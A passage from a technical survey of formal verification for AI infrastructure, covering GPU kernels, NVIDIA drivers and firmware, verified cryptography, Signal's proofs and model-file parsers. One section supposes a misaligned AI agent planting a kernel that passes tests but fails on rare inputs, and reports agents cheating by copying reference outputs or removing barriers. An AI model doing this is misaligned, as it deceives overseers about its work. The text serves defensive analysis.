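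SentryWard's own model simplifies memory differently, by assuming that every thread sees a write immediately. On real GPUs, writes can be delayed, and different threads can see them in different orders. Researchers published a formal model of these effects for PTX in 2019, but SentryWard doesn't include them. Proofs about PTX also don't cover NVIDIA's translation of PTX into the chip's machine code.

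Some researchers have instead designed languages in which a programmer proves a kernel correct while writing it. Kuiper lets programmers prove, in the same language as the kernel, that it has no races and computes the correct result. Exo-GPU checks that a parallel program for tensor cores does the same as a sequential one, which is much easier to read and test. These guarantees cover the program as written in Kuiper or Exo-GPU, so users still have to trust the translation to PTX. A tool such as SentryWard could check the translated kernel. Neither language helps with the large amount of existing CUDA code unless somebody rewrites it.

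### Which faults would help an attacker

Out-of-bounds accesses are probably the most useful faults for an attacker. Because vLLM's users share one pool of cache memory, a read at the wrong address could leak one user's data into another's reply. A write at the wrong address could alter the model's weights. The GPU's page tables would not prevent either error, because the memory belongs to a single process. The attacker would need some influence over the address, perhaps through the length of a prompt.

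A data race normally produces only wrong numbers. It becomes more dangerous if the program uses a wrong number as an address, or if a thread reads a buffer that still holds another request's data. SentryWard found a race in a PyTorch function that returns the position of the k-th smallest number in a list, and later code could easily use that position as an index. Barrier divergence is more likely to help an attacker hang a server.

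Bounds and race checks therefore offer most of the security benefit, and they are easier than proving equivalence. Current tools are weakest on kernels whose memory addresses depend on data, where the risk is greatest. vLLM's attention kernels are an example, because they look up the location of each cache block in a table. Volta rejects such kernels. SentryWard can accept them if the user supplies limits on the values in the table, but the code that fills the table then has to respect those limits.

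Wrong numbers from a kernel are usually a reliability problem, but they could also be sabotage. A malicious contributor or a misaligned AI agent could write a kernel that passes its tests and gives wrong results only for rare inputs. Chatterjee and colleagues report that AI agents already cheat in simpler ways, such as by copying the reference's output or removing barriers to gain speed. A proof of equivalence is a good defence because it covers every input, including rare ones that tests can miss.

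Proofs that model floating-point arithmetic as real arithmetic treat (x + c) − c as equal to x, although rounding can wipe out x if c is very large. A saboteur could make c depend on another input, so that the error appeared only when that input was unusually large. Most of the tools above would accept this kernel, but an attempt to prove it correct in floating-point arithmetic would fail.

None of these proofs would stop an attacker who can run their own GPU kernel, as in the GPUBreach attack. A cloud provider cannot expect hostile customers to verify their code, so it has to rely on the GPU's page tables and the driver that sets them up.

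## Accelerator drivers and firmware

A GPU uses page tables to keep one customer's GPU kernels out of another customer's memory, but this works only if the driver writes the tables correctly. The driver depends on firmware, the software that runs on small control processors inside the GPU. No GPU driver appears to have a full correctness proof. NVIDIA has proved properties of some of its firmware, and several research groups want to move the most important checks into components small enough to verify.

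### From a library call to the chip

On an NVIDIA system, a program launches a GPU kernel by calling the CUDA libraries, which run inside the program's own process and use NVIDIA's two-part driver. The privileged part of the driver runs inside the operating-system kernel and passes much of its work to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a control processor on the GPU.

| Part | Where it runs | Main job | Source code |
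| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA libraries and user-level driver | CPU, in the application | Prepare data and commands | Mostly closed |
| Privileged driver | CPU, in the operating-system kernel | Memory, page tables, isolation | Open since 2022 |
| GSP firmware | GPU | Initialisation, resource management | Closed |
| Firmware of the security processors | GPU | Secure boot, attestation | Closed |

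NVIDIA's open driver relies on closed GSP firmware, which does a good part of the work that AMD and Intel do in their Linux drivers (Hackaday, 2022). According to the technical site threedots.ovh, the compiled core of NVIDIA's closed privileged driver takes up 44 MB and that of the open one 6.3 MB, although the closed version also contains firmware for other control processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* identified 1,588 types of command that can pass between the open driver and the GSP. An auditor can read the driver code that sends a command but not the firmware that carries it out. Since NVIDIA supports Blackwell and later GPUs only with the open driver, this limit applies to all of its new AI servers.

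### How a GPU checks its firmware

Secure boot is meant to ensure that the control processors run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. On the Hopper generation, the GSP starts in four steps:

1. Permanent code in another processor, the Foundation Security Processor, checks that processor's own firmware.
2. The privileged driver puts the GSP's firmware in main memory and sends the security processor its address and signature.
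3. The security processor copies a small first program from there and checks the signature.
4. The first program copies the much larger GSP firmware into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.

The GPU has to copy the firmware out of main memory before checking it. If it checked first, an attacker who controlled the host could replace the firmware between the check and the copy.

A valid signature proves where the firmware came from, but NVIDIA can sign firmware that contains a bug. An attacker could also install an old signed version with a known flaw, unless the chip rejects version numbers below a stored minimum. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also describes a physical attack in which a brief disturbance of the supply voltage, timed to the signature check, can make the chip accept an invalid signature. A proof about the boot code would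 not rule out this attack, because the disturbance stops the processor from executing the code as written.

### NVIDIA's firmware in SPARK

SPARK is a subset of the Ada programming language that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. Programmers add preconditions and postconditions, and automatic provers check them, much as Verus does for Rust. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* is the main account of NVIDIA's experience with SPARK. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, so its case study is likely to favour successes, though it quotes NVIDIA's engineers by name.

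Starting in late 2018, a small NVIDIA team converted nearly all the code of two existing C programs to SPARK in three months. One program serves as the root of trust for several security processors, and the other resizes protected memory regions. NVIDIA then used SPARK for the code that authenticates the GPU's firmware image, parts of the permanent boot code, and components of an isolation kernel, which separates programs on an embedded processor. By mid-2022, the number of SPARK-trained developers had risen from five to more than fifty.

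SPARK's developers distinguish five levels of assurance. Most of NVIDIA's code seems to reach the third, the absence of run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds accesses. Suppose that firmware has to read part of a buffer, and an attacker chooses the offset and length:

```
faulty check:    offset + length <= size
correct check:   length <= size   and   offset <= size - length
```

A bounds check that adds an offset to a length and compares the sum with the buffer size can fail if the sum wraps around. With 32-bit unsigned numbers, an offset of 4,294,967,000 and a length of 1,000 add up to 704, so the check would accept them for a buffer of 4,096 bytes. A SPARK prover has to show that every access lies inside the buffer, so it would not accept code that relied on this check. It could still accept code that read the wrong part of the buffer.

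Cameron Buschardt, the architect of an embedded operating system at NVIDIA, needed to prove that critical code matched a formal model. His first attempts with non-trivial algorithms were "disastrous", but he was later surprised by how much his team could prove. When he compared SPARK modules with equivalent ones in C, he found almost identical machine code and no difference in speed. His team could leave out the run-time checks that Ada programs normally contain because it had proved that the errors they catch could not occur.

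James Xu, who manages GPU software security, had expected development to take twice as long as in C. He called the actual effect on schedules "a minor annoyance", provided that teams chose small, well-isolated components. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much work it would take to convert a driver with millions of lines.

The guarantees also weaken where SPARK code calls C. Bristol's *Proving Safety at Scale* reports NVIDIA's position that SPARK can prove such a call meets its precondition, but engineers must test whether the C code produces the promised result. NVIDIA puts 10 to 40 control processors on each chip and uses SPARK only for selected firmware, so an attacker may still find unproved code on the same chip.

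### Flaws in drivers and the container toolkit

AI companies often run their software in containers, which package a program with its files but share the host's operating-system kernel. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the GPU. Part of it runs on the host with full privileges, so a bug in that part can let code in a container take over the host.

In September 2024, NVIDIA patched a flaw with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaw was a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Typically in such a race, a privileged program checks that a path leads to a harmless file, and an attacker redirects the path before the program uses it. The GPU's boot sequence avoids this kind of error by copying data before checking it. Trend Micro examined the patch that October and found that a specially crafted container could still reach the host's files.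 NVIDIA disclosed another such race in July 2026, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists with a score of 8.5.

The July 2025 flaw was simpler. *NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that a privileged helper on the host inherited settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious container could use one of these settings to make the helper load the attacker's code. SC Media reported Wiz's estimate that about 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable.

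In May 2026 NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its display drivers, which its data-centre GPUs also use. ADGM, an Abu Dhabi financial centre, warned its members about several of them, including use of memory after the driver had freed it and improper access to GPU resources. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) describes a race condition that appears only when the compiler or processor reorders memory operations.

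| Flaw | Property that would have excluded it |
| --- | --- |
| Container toolkit, 2024 and 2026: race between check and use | The toolkit uses exactly the object it checked, whatever the container does meanwhile |
| Container toolkit, 2025: inherited settings | Nothing in a container affects which code a privileged process loads |
| Driver, 2026: use of freed memory | Memory safety |
| Driver, 2026: improper access to GPU resources | Each process can reach only the resources assigned to it |
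| Driver, 2026: reordered memory operations | Correct synchronisation under every order the compiler and processor allow |
| GPUBreach, 2026: driver trusts data from the GPU | Memory safety, even if the GPU writes arbitrary values |

Xu estimates that about 70% of common vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK. Memory safety would have excluded only two of the six kinds in the table, but the table is a small selection with many toolkit flaws, so it does not contradict his estimate. The table does show that the toolkit needs proofs of properties other than memory safety. For the 2025 flaw, the property to prove is a form of noninterference, which would have covered the dangerous setting even if no engineer had thought of it.

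The last row depends on an easily mistaken assumption about the data the driver receives from the GPU. When Lin and colleagues corrupted that data, the driver wrote outside its own buffers. The same driver would have counted as safe under a proof that assumed the data was well-formed.

### Why a full driver proof is hard

A driver proof needs a model of the hardware, and outsiders cannot write an accurate one for an NVIDIA GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports a read of all 4.2 million positions in an H100's 16 MB register window, through which the host controls the chip. In confidential computing mode, 1,042 positions still returned non-zero values. NVIDIA has not published what each register does, so nobody outside the company can state with confidence what a write to one of them might change. A proof would also have to cover the closed GSP firmware or assume that it behaves correctly.

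Concurrency makes the proof harder still. Many processes call the driver at once from different processor cores, while the GPU independently reads and writes the same memory. Suppose one core stores data and then sets a flag to signal that the data is ready. If the processor makes the flag visible first, another core can read stale data even though both programs look correct line by line. The verified kernel CertiKOS shows that a proof can cover several cores, but CertiKOS has about 6,500 lines, and AMD's driver is nearly a thousand times as long.

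The code also changes constantly. Phoronix's *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* reported that AMD's driver had grown from four million to more than six million lines in less than four years. By then it made up 15% of the Linux kernel's code. On average, it gained as many lines each week as the entire verified part of seL4 contains, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because many of AMD's lines are in header files that only list hardware registers. NVIDIA's driver parts must all come from the same release, so a proof that spans the driver and the firmware would have to be revisited with every update.

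### A small mediator

A more practical goal is to leave the driver unverified and prove a small program that controls its most dangerous operations. The driver would no longer write page tables directly. It would send each change to the mediator, which might apply a rule like this:

```
map page p for process A only if
    A owns p
    and p does not hold a page table
    and p has been erased since its previous owner used it
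```

The theorem would be that no sequence of requests, however malicious, gives one process access to another's memory. GPU calculations would run at full speed because the mediator would act only when a memory mapping changes. The monitor that Shi and colleagues built to protect users' prompts has a similar structure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* mentions a complementary approach, Honeycomb, which analyses each GPU program before it loads.

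GPUBreach broke the second condition by flipping a bit in an existing page table, without making any request. A mediator could still have made the attack harder. Lin and colleagues had to get page tables placed between rows of memory that they controlled. They found that NVIDIA's driver keeps its first 2 MB region of page tables far from users' data, but takes further regions from the same pool as that data. A mediator could keep all page tables away from users' data, and a proof could show that it always does.

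The larger difficulty is that the GSP can access all of the GPU's memory. A mediator on the CPU would therefore have to trust the GSP's firmware, or part of the mediator would have to run on the GPU. A possible basis for this is NVIDIA's existing separation kernel, which RISC-V International says divides the company's control processors into partitions that engineers can verify separately. But only NVIDIA could use it to confine the GSP's own code, and customers would have to trust the result unless the company published the source and proofs.

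### A guarantee processor beside each AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would let states and companies prove claims about their AI development without revealing the model. They could prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computation. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate guarantee processor, which would observe the data going in and out and sign statements about it. Its owners could also configure it to block computations that break an agreed rule.

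The guarantee processor is a better candidate for formal verification than the AI chip. It can be smaller and simpler, speed matters less, and its designers could publish everything without revealing the chip maker's secrets. An obvious theorem to prove is that it never accepts an update without the required approvals. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's result, which would limit the damage from a back door in one of them.

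A processor that rechecks a sample of the AI chip's work would need considerable computing power, possibly as much as one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU. It would also need reliable data. Petrie and Aarne favour building it into the network card, because traffic between servers has to pass through the card and data-centre operators can replace the card. A processor that reads the GPU's memory through a spare slot would be easier to add, but an attacker might feed it false data.

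Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a built-in version to all leading AI chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. Even if manufacturers had started when the proposal appeared in April 2025, the new chips would not displace the older ones before about the end of 2028. The enclosure is probably a harder problem than the software, because it has to resist states that physically possess the chips, and no proof about a program can show that it will.

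### Formal checks on the chip design

Proofs about firmware also assume that the processor works as documented. AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021) describes how NVIDIA's security testers attacked firmware written in SPARK and instead found a weakness in the RISC-V instruction set it ran on.

Chip designers can apply formal methods before manufacture. They describe a chip in a hardware language that specifies how its registers change with each clock cycle. A model checker can then search every reachable state of a block for a violation of a stated rule, and other tools check that an optimised circuit behaves as the original description specifies. Engineers usually verify individual blocks, because the number of states grows too quickly with the size of the design to check a whole accelerator. These proofs cover the logical design, so they don't rule out manufacturing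 faults, voltage attacks or Rowhammer.

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines access control in NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. It focuses on the block that receives configuration requests and forwards them to the accelerator's other units, some of which read and write memory directly. Each request has 50 bits: 32 for data, 16 for an address and 2 for the type of operation. None of these bits identifies the sender or its privileges, so the block cannot restrict access based on either.

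An automated AI workflow wrote the tests, and the researchers ran them in simulation. The block accepted all 31 requests. It forwarded 30 to working units without a privilege check and sent the other, which used an unassigned address, to a dummy unit. The simulation is enough to show that a privilege check is missing, although 31 requests could not prove that a check always works.

Some chips with NVDLA may avoid this vulnerability because the surrounding design stops untrusted senders from reaching the block. Hasan and colleagues recommend such a filter, or an extra field that identifies the sender. If a designer relied on the filter, a proof about NVDLA alone would have to assume that every request was authorised, and somebody would have to prove that assumption separately for each chip.

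## Verified cryptographic libraries and protocols

AI clusters depend on cryptography in many places, including the signature check on a GPU's firmware. TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, encrypts prompts and answers in transit. Operators encrypt stored weights and can withhold the key from any machine that fails attestation. A developer's signature on a model file lets a server detect later changes to the weights. These protections share a few basic operations, called primitives, such as ciphers, hash functions and key exchanges. Primitives suit formal verification unusually well because published standards define them in exact mathematical terms and their code is short and seldom changes.

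### What there is to prove about a primitive

Engineers try to prove that cryptographic code computes the function specified in its standard, is memory-safe, and does not reveal secrets through its timing.

Cryptographic code does arithmetic on large numbers, and a routine that drops a carry may fail on so few inputs that random tests never find them. An attacker who has read the code can search for those inputs. Memory safety matters because cryptographic code often processes data before authenticating the sender.

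Timing needs a different kind of proof. Suppose a program has to choose between two values, a and b, according to a secret bit s:

```
with a branch:      if s = 1 then r := a else r := b

without a branch:   m := 0 - s
                    r := (a AND m) OR (b AND NOT m)
```

In the second version, m is all ones if s is 1 and all zeros if s is 0, so both versions give the same answer. But the branch in the first version can reveal s through the running time and the processor's branch predictor. Cryptographers call code constant-time if no branch or memory address depends on a secret. This is a form of noninterference that assumes the attacker can see every branch and address.

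Bhargavan (2026) points out in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that optimising compilers can turn constant-time source code back into branching code. It is therefore safest to prove the constant-time property for the assembly code. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues present a logic for such proofs in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*. The logic compares runs of a program in a realistic model of the processor.

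Even then, the usual definition can be too weak. Some processors take longer to divide some numbers than others, so the time taken to divide a secret number can reveal it, even without any branch. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM*, Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024) describe how their company, Cryspen, found a new timing bug caused by such a division in several implementations of Kyber, a key exchange meant to resist quantum computers.

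### From a formula to C code

Curve25519, a key exchange that TLS often uses, calculates modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by p. Processors multiply 64-bit numbers, so programs usually split each 255-bit number into five parts of 51 bits, called limbs. The method is easier to follow with p = 13, which is 2⁴ − 3, and two limbs of 2 bits:

```
a = a0 + 4·a1          b = b0 + 4·b1

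a·b = a0·b0 + 4·(a0·b1 + a1·b0) + 16·a1·b1
    ≡ (a0·b0 + 3·a1·b1) + 4·(a0·b1 + a1·b0)
```

The last step replaces 16 with 3, its remainder when divided by 13, so no division is necessary. For a = 11 and b = 7, the limbs are (3, 2) and (3, 1), and the formula gives 15 + 4 × 9 = 51. This leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 13, as does 11 × 7 = 77. Since 15 and 9 are too big for 2-bit limbs, the program then has to carry the excess, a step where programmers tend to make mistakes.

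Fiat-Crypto, a tool from MIT, writes such routines automatically. Its developers proved in Coq that the general method works for any modulus of this shape and any suitable choice of limbs. An engineer supplies 2²⁵⁵ − 19 and five limbs, and verified steps then reduce the general method to plain arithmetic. The lowest limb of the product becomes:

```
c0 = a0·b0 + 19·(a1·b4 + a2·b3 + a3·b2 + a4·b1)
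```

Fiat-Crypto also has to show that no intermediate result overflows. If every input limb is below 3 × 2⁵¹, each product is below 9 × 2¹⁰², and c0 adds up the equivalent of 77 products. The total is below 2¹¹², so it fits in a 128-bit variable. The generated C code has no loops or branches, but users still have to trust the C compiler. Google uses Fiat-Crypto's output in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome.

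### HACL\*, EverCrypt and the AWS libraries

HACL\* covers complete primitives, including ciphers, hash functions and signatures. Researchers at Inria, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University wrote it in F\*, a language with a built-in verifier, and a special compiler translates the F\* into C. Bhargavan, who helped lead the project, says 245,000 lines of F\* produce 135,000 lines of code. Firefox and Linux use parts of HACL\*. Python has included its hash functions since version 3.12, though Python normally uses OpenSSL's when they are available.

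EverCrypt combines HACL\* with assembly code that its developers verified using the Vale language. It selects the fastest version that the processor supports. The proof also has to cover this choice, because running an instruction that the processor lacks would crash the program.

AWS wrote a TLS library, s2n, which has handled connections to its S3 storage service since 2017. AWS and the company Galois proved that parts of s2n, including its message authentication code and the order of steps in a TLS connection, match short specifications, and AWS rechecks the proofs when the code changes. AWS's general cryptographic library, AWS-LC, began as a fork of BoringSSL. Selected algorithms in AWS-LC have proofs, some of which cover only certain input lengths. For the most computationally demanding arithmetic, AWS-LC uses s2n-bignum, a collection of assembly routines that AWS engineers verified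 as machine code in the proof assistant HOL Light, so the proofs don't rely on a compiler being correct.

Verification has slowed code less here than in any other layer of the stack. EverCrypt's developers measured their Curve25519 operation at about 114,000 cycles on an Intel laptop processor, compared with 115,000 for the fastest unverified assembly code. Fiat-Crypto's code took about 145,000, mainly because it is portable C rather than assembly written for one type of processor. Proofs can also lead to faster code, because they let engineers use optimisations that would be too hard to review by hand. Verified RSA routines let AWS produce between 33% and 94% more signatures per second on its Graviton2 processors, depending on the key size.

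Other large companies are following. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs for the library that protects its operating systems and cloud services. Apple has published a plan for verifying corecrypto, which runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. AI models can now do much of the verification work. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent verified a library for which people had already written proofs, using 48.5% as many lines. The agent also corrected one of its own intermediate specifications after a machine-checked counterexample showed that it was false.

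### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

A connection can be insecure even when its cryptographic primitives are correct, if the program combines them badly. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs about the complete protocol that the messaging app Signal uses. Signal is not part of an AI server, but the method could apply to TLS, which has similar goals.

Signal sets up its first key with a handshake called PQXDH, then changes keys constantly. In the simplest step, it calculates each key from the previous one with a one-way function and deletes the old key. Someone who steals a key cannot calculate the earlier ones, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. The thief could still calculate later keys, so the two devices regularly add fresh random secrets. After that, the thief can no longer calculate new keys, a property called post-compromise security.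 Signal's current design, the Triple Ratchet, includes secrets from a post-quantum key exchange.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved forward secrecy, post-compromise security, authentication and the secrecy of the handshake for compiled code. The work had four parts:

1. **Specification.** People and AI models turned Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification.
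2. **Machine-code semantics.** The researchers defined in Lean what instructions for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, do to the processor's registers and memory. An addition, for example, puts the sum of two registers modulo 2⁶⁴ into a third.
3. **Proof.** Agents based on Google's Gemini models searched for proofs without human guidance.
4. **Gatekeeping.** The system accepted a proof only if Lean's core checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by proving something easier.

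Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, reports that five people directed the agents for four weeks. The code contains about 140,000 instructions, and the proofs come to about 6.5 million lines, or 46 lines per instruction. (The summary of DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million".)

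Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to read the millions of lines of Lean that a reader asked about in a comment on Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. People do have to read the specifications and the processor model, which total about 26,000 lines. The AI agents also flagged about 1% of the code for human review.

The proofs are either symbolic or computational. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so that only someone with the key can read a message. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and shows that any practical attack on the protocol would also break one of its primitives. Computational proofs are more realistic but usually harder. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. Only a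 symbolic proof covers a future quantum attacker, and only for the handshake.

To test the system, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the code. One made the program save an insecure session state, and the other weakened a check on a public key when two users reconnected. In both cases the agents proved that the program violated a security theorem. This is much better evidence than a failed proof, which might only mean that the agents had given up. Still, two known bugs are a small test. The team found no new flaws in the code it examined, but found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of Signal's design.

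The proofs cover a small command-line program built with Signal's library, not the phone apps. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, key generation, use on several devices and side channels such as timing leaks among the exclusions. The proofs also assume that the primitives are sound.

Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The claim to be first depends on the qualifications "unmodified" and "widely used", because Nasrabadi (2025) had already presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying protocols in Arm and RISC-V machine code. A separate project, Signal Shot, aims to verify Signal's Rust source code in Lean, according to slides by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean.

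### Faults in libraries advertised as verified

Signal's code also depends on hpke-rs, an encryption library from Cryspen. Cryspen's main product is libcrux, a Rust library that contains HACL\* code and newer verified code for post-quantum algorithms. The company advertised "the highest level of assurance", a phrase that Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes before listing vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic code, followed it a week later with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), in which "CE Labs" means Cryspen. These are the most instructive of the faults:

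| Fault | Location |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong output on some processors | Unverified substitute for a processor instruction |
| Message counter returns to zero | hpke-rs |
| Program accepts a key that makes the shared secret zero | hpke-rs |
| One malformed message crashes the program | Decryption code in libcrux-psq |
| Wrong rounding and a missing conversion step | Specification of ML-KEM, the standard based on Kyber |
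| False claim that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | ML-KEM proof that the build did not check |

The counter bug in hpke-rs is the most dangerous. Ciphers such as AES-GCM need a different number, called a nonce, for every message under the same key. hpke-rs counted messages in 32 bits, so the count returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and the nonces repeated. An attacker could then forge messages or, with another cipher, recover their contents. A chat app would probably never send that many messages under one key, but a service sending 100,000 a second would reach that number in about 12 hours. A routine attempt to prove that the counter cannot overflow would have exposed the bug.

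The faults in the specification are stranger, because the Rust code was right. ML-KEM stores some numbers in a shortened form of d bits and later expands them. The standard and Cryspen's specification gave different formulas for expanding x:

```
standard:                   (3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d    rounded down
Cryspen's specification:    (3329·x + 1664) / 2^d       rounded down
```

For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Correct code cannot satisfy this specification, so an attempt to finish the proof would have failed and revealed the mistake. But the build settings made F\* accept this part without checking it. They also made it accept the false claim about 12-bit numbers, while a status page listed the file containing that claim as fully verified.

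Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the earlier reports on the day that Symbolic Software published the specification faults. He wrote that the known bugs were in unverified parts, that libcrux was still a pre-release, and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. He said that HACL\* had a similar history. In nine years, users mostly found bugs in its 1,800 lines of unverified C, and the team twice had to correct a specification. This fits the pattern in seL4 and CompCert. The specification faults do not refute it, since the code that runs was correct, but they do undermine the claim that Cryspen had proved it correct. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with the build settings that Symbolic Software found.

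The two companies are in open conflict, and Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account before adopting its fixes. But Symbolic Software's technical claims are easy to check because it gives the exact lines of code. Cryspen has since begun to revise its documentation, and in *libcrux 0.0.4* it promises a security advisory for every release that fixes bugs.

In March, Symbolic Software (2026) reported five more faults in Cryspen's TLS-related projects. One TLS client did not check certificates, so it could have set up an encrypted connection to an attacker.

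## Verified parsers for model files and network messages

A signature on a model file shows who published it, but a server still has to read the file safely, and many people load models from publishers they don't know. A parser is the code that turns raw bytes into structured data, such as tensors or commands. Parsers are exposed to attack because an attacker can choose every byte they read, including the numbers that determine how much to read next and from where. Mistakes can survive for a long time even in heavily used code. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) describes a missing bounds check that developers added to Linux's code for TCP, a basic internet protocol, in 2019, when that source file was about 20 years old.

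How much a correct parser helps depends on the format. Pickle files contain instructions, while GGUF and safetensors files contain only data.

### Pickle files can run code

Python's pickle module can save almost any Python object, and PyTorch has long used it to store models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine. Some instructions put numbers or text on a stack, and others import a Python function by name or call it with arguments from the stack. Ordinary models need the import and call instructions to rebuild their objects. An attacker can use the same instructions to import and call a function that runs operating-system commands, so the malicious code runs while the model is loading.

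A restricted loader allows only functions on an approved list, which stops such attacks but also blocks some harmless models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such loader, PickleBall, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models. A scanner looks for suspicious instructions before anyone loads the file. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses on its model-sharing site, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

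Scanners can also miss attacks. Pickle has a registry that lets a file refer to functions by number. Qin and colleagues found that a file can change a registry entry and then use its number to reach a dangerous function without importing that function by name. The scanner ModelScan missed every example. The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The benchmark contains attacks that the researchers already knew about, so this result is weaker evidence that DITTO would catch new ones.

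Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Older repositories probably add a lot to this exposure. *PickleBall* (2025), the paper that introduced the loader, found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising, and that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle file in place. However, Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library loads the safetensors file by default when a repository has both.

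### Memory errors in GGUF loaders

GGUF is the model file format used by llama.cpp, a C and C++ program for running language models, and by Ollama, a popular tool for running them locally. A GGUF file contains metadata, a description of each tensor and the tensors' values. None of this is code, so a correct loader cannot run anything from the file. But loaders have had bugs in how they handle the sizes and positions stored in it.

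In July 2025, llama.cpp's developers fixed an integer overflow that could make the loader read and write outside its buffer, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025). The fix missed some places, and Mondoo's *CVE-2026-27940* describes a later flaw in the same file that let an attacker write at least 528 bytes past the end of a buffer. A third flaw, listed in Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298*, made another function calculate a tensor's size as far smaller than it was. A proof of memory safety would have covered all of these calculations.

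Ollama had a more serious flaw that probably affected over 300,000 servers, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026). A malicious model file could give a tensor a position and size that extended past the end of the file. When Ollama converted the model to lower precision, it read past its buffer and copied whatever was there into the new model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* warns that the copied data could include passwords for other services, system prompts and users' conversations. The attacker could then make the server upload the new model to their own machine, because Ollama didn't authenticate these requests by default.

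Ollama's loader is written in Go, which normally checks array bounds. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes a related flaw in which the developers had skipped those checks by using Go's "unsafe" feature. A parser can also fail with the checks in place. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026) describes a GGUF file of less than one kilobyte that crashes an Ollama server by making it try to reserve an enormous amount of memory.

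### The safetensors audit

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle. A file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the JSON header that follows. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file contains the tensors' values. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* reports that the format cut the time to load a large model, BLOOM, onto eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds, mainly because each GPU can read just the part it needs.

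Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits examined the Safetensors library for a week in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) list ten findings in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, three of medium severity and none of high severity. They rate the library's memory safety as strong and its arithmetic as weak.

The auditors found that the library accepted extra data after the last tensor, so an attacker could build a file that is valid in two formats at once. A security team might inspect one model in the file while the server loads the other. To illustrate this, the auditors made their report a PDF that is also a valid ZIP archive.

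JSON causes a similar problem. If a header lists the same tensor twice, the official library rejects the file, but some JSON parsers keep the first entry and others keep the last, so two programs could load different weights from the same file. The auditors recommended replacing the JSON header with a binary format specified precisely enough for a tool to generate the parser. Hugging Face now forbids duplicate entries, but it has kept JSON and warns that other parsers may not enforce the rule.

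*Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, by EleutherAI, one of the audit's sponsors, says that the auditors found no way to run code through the library, but that it is "impossible to prove the absence of flaws". That is true of an audit, but a proof can rule out a particular kind of flaw.

### Checking a safetensors header

docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, the source code of a recent version, contains the checks that the library now makes. In simplified notation, with N for the header's length:

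```
1.  N <= 100,000,000   and   8 + N <= file size
2.  the first tensor begins at 0, and each other tensor
    begins where the previous one ends
3.  for each tensor:
    end - begin = (product of its shape) * (bits per element) / 8
4.  8 + N + (end of the last tensor) = file size
```

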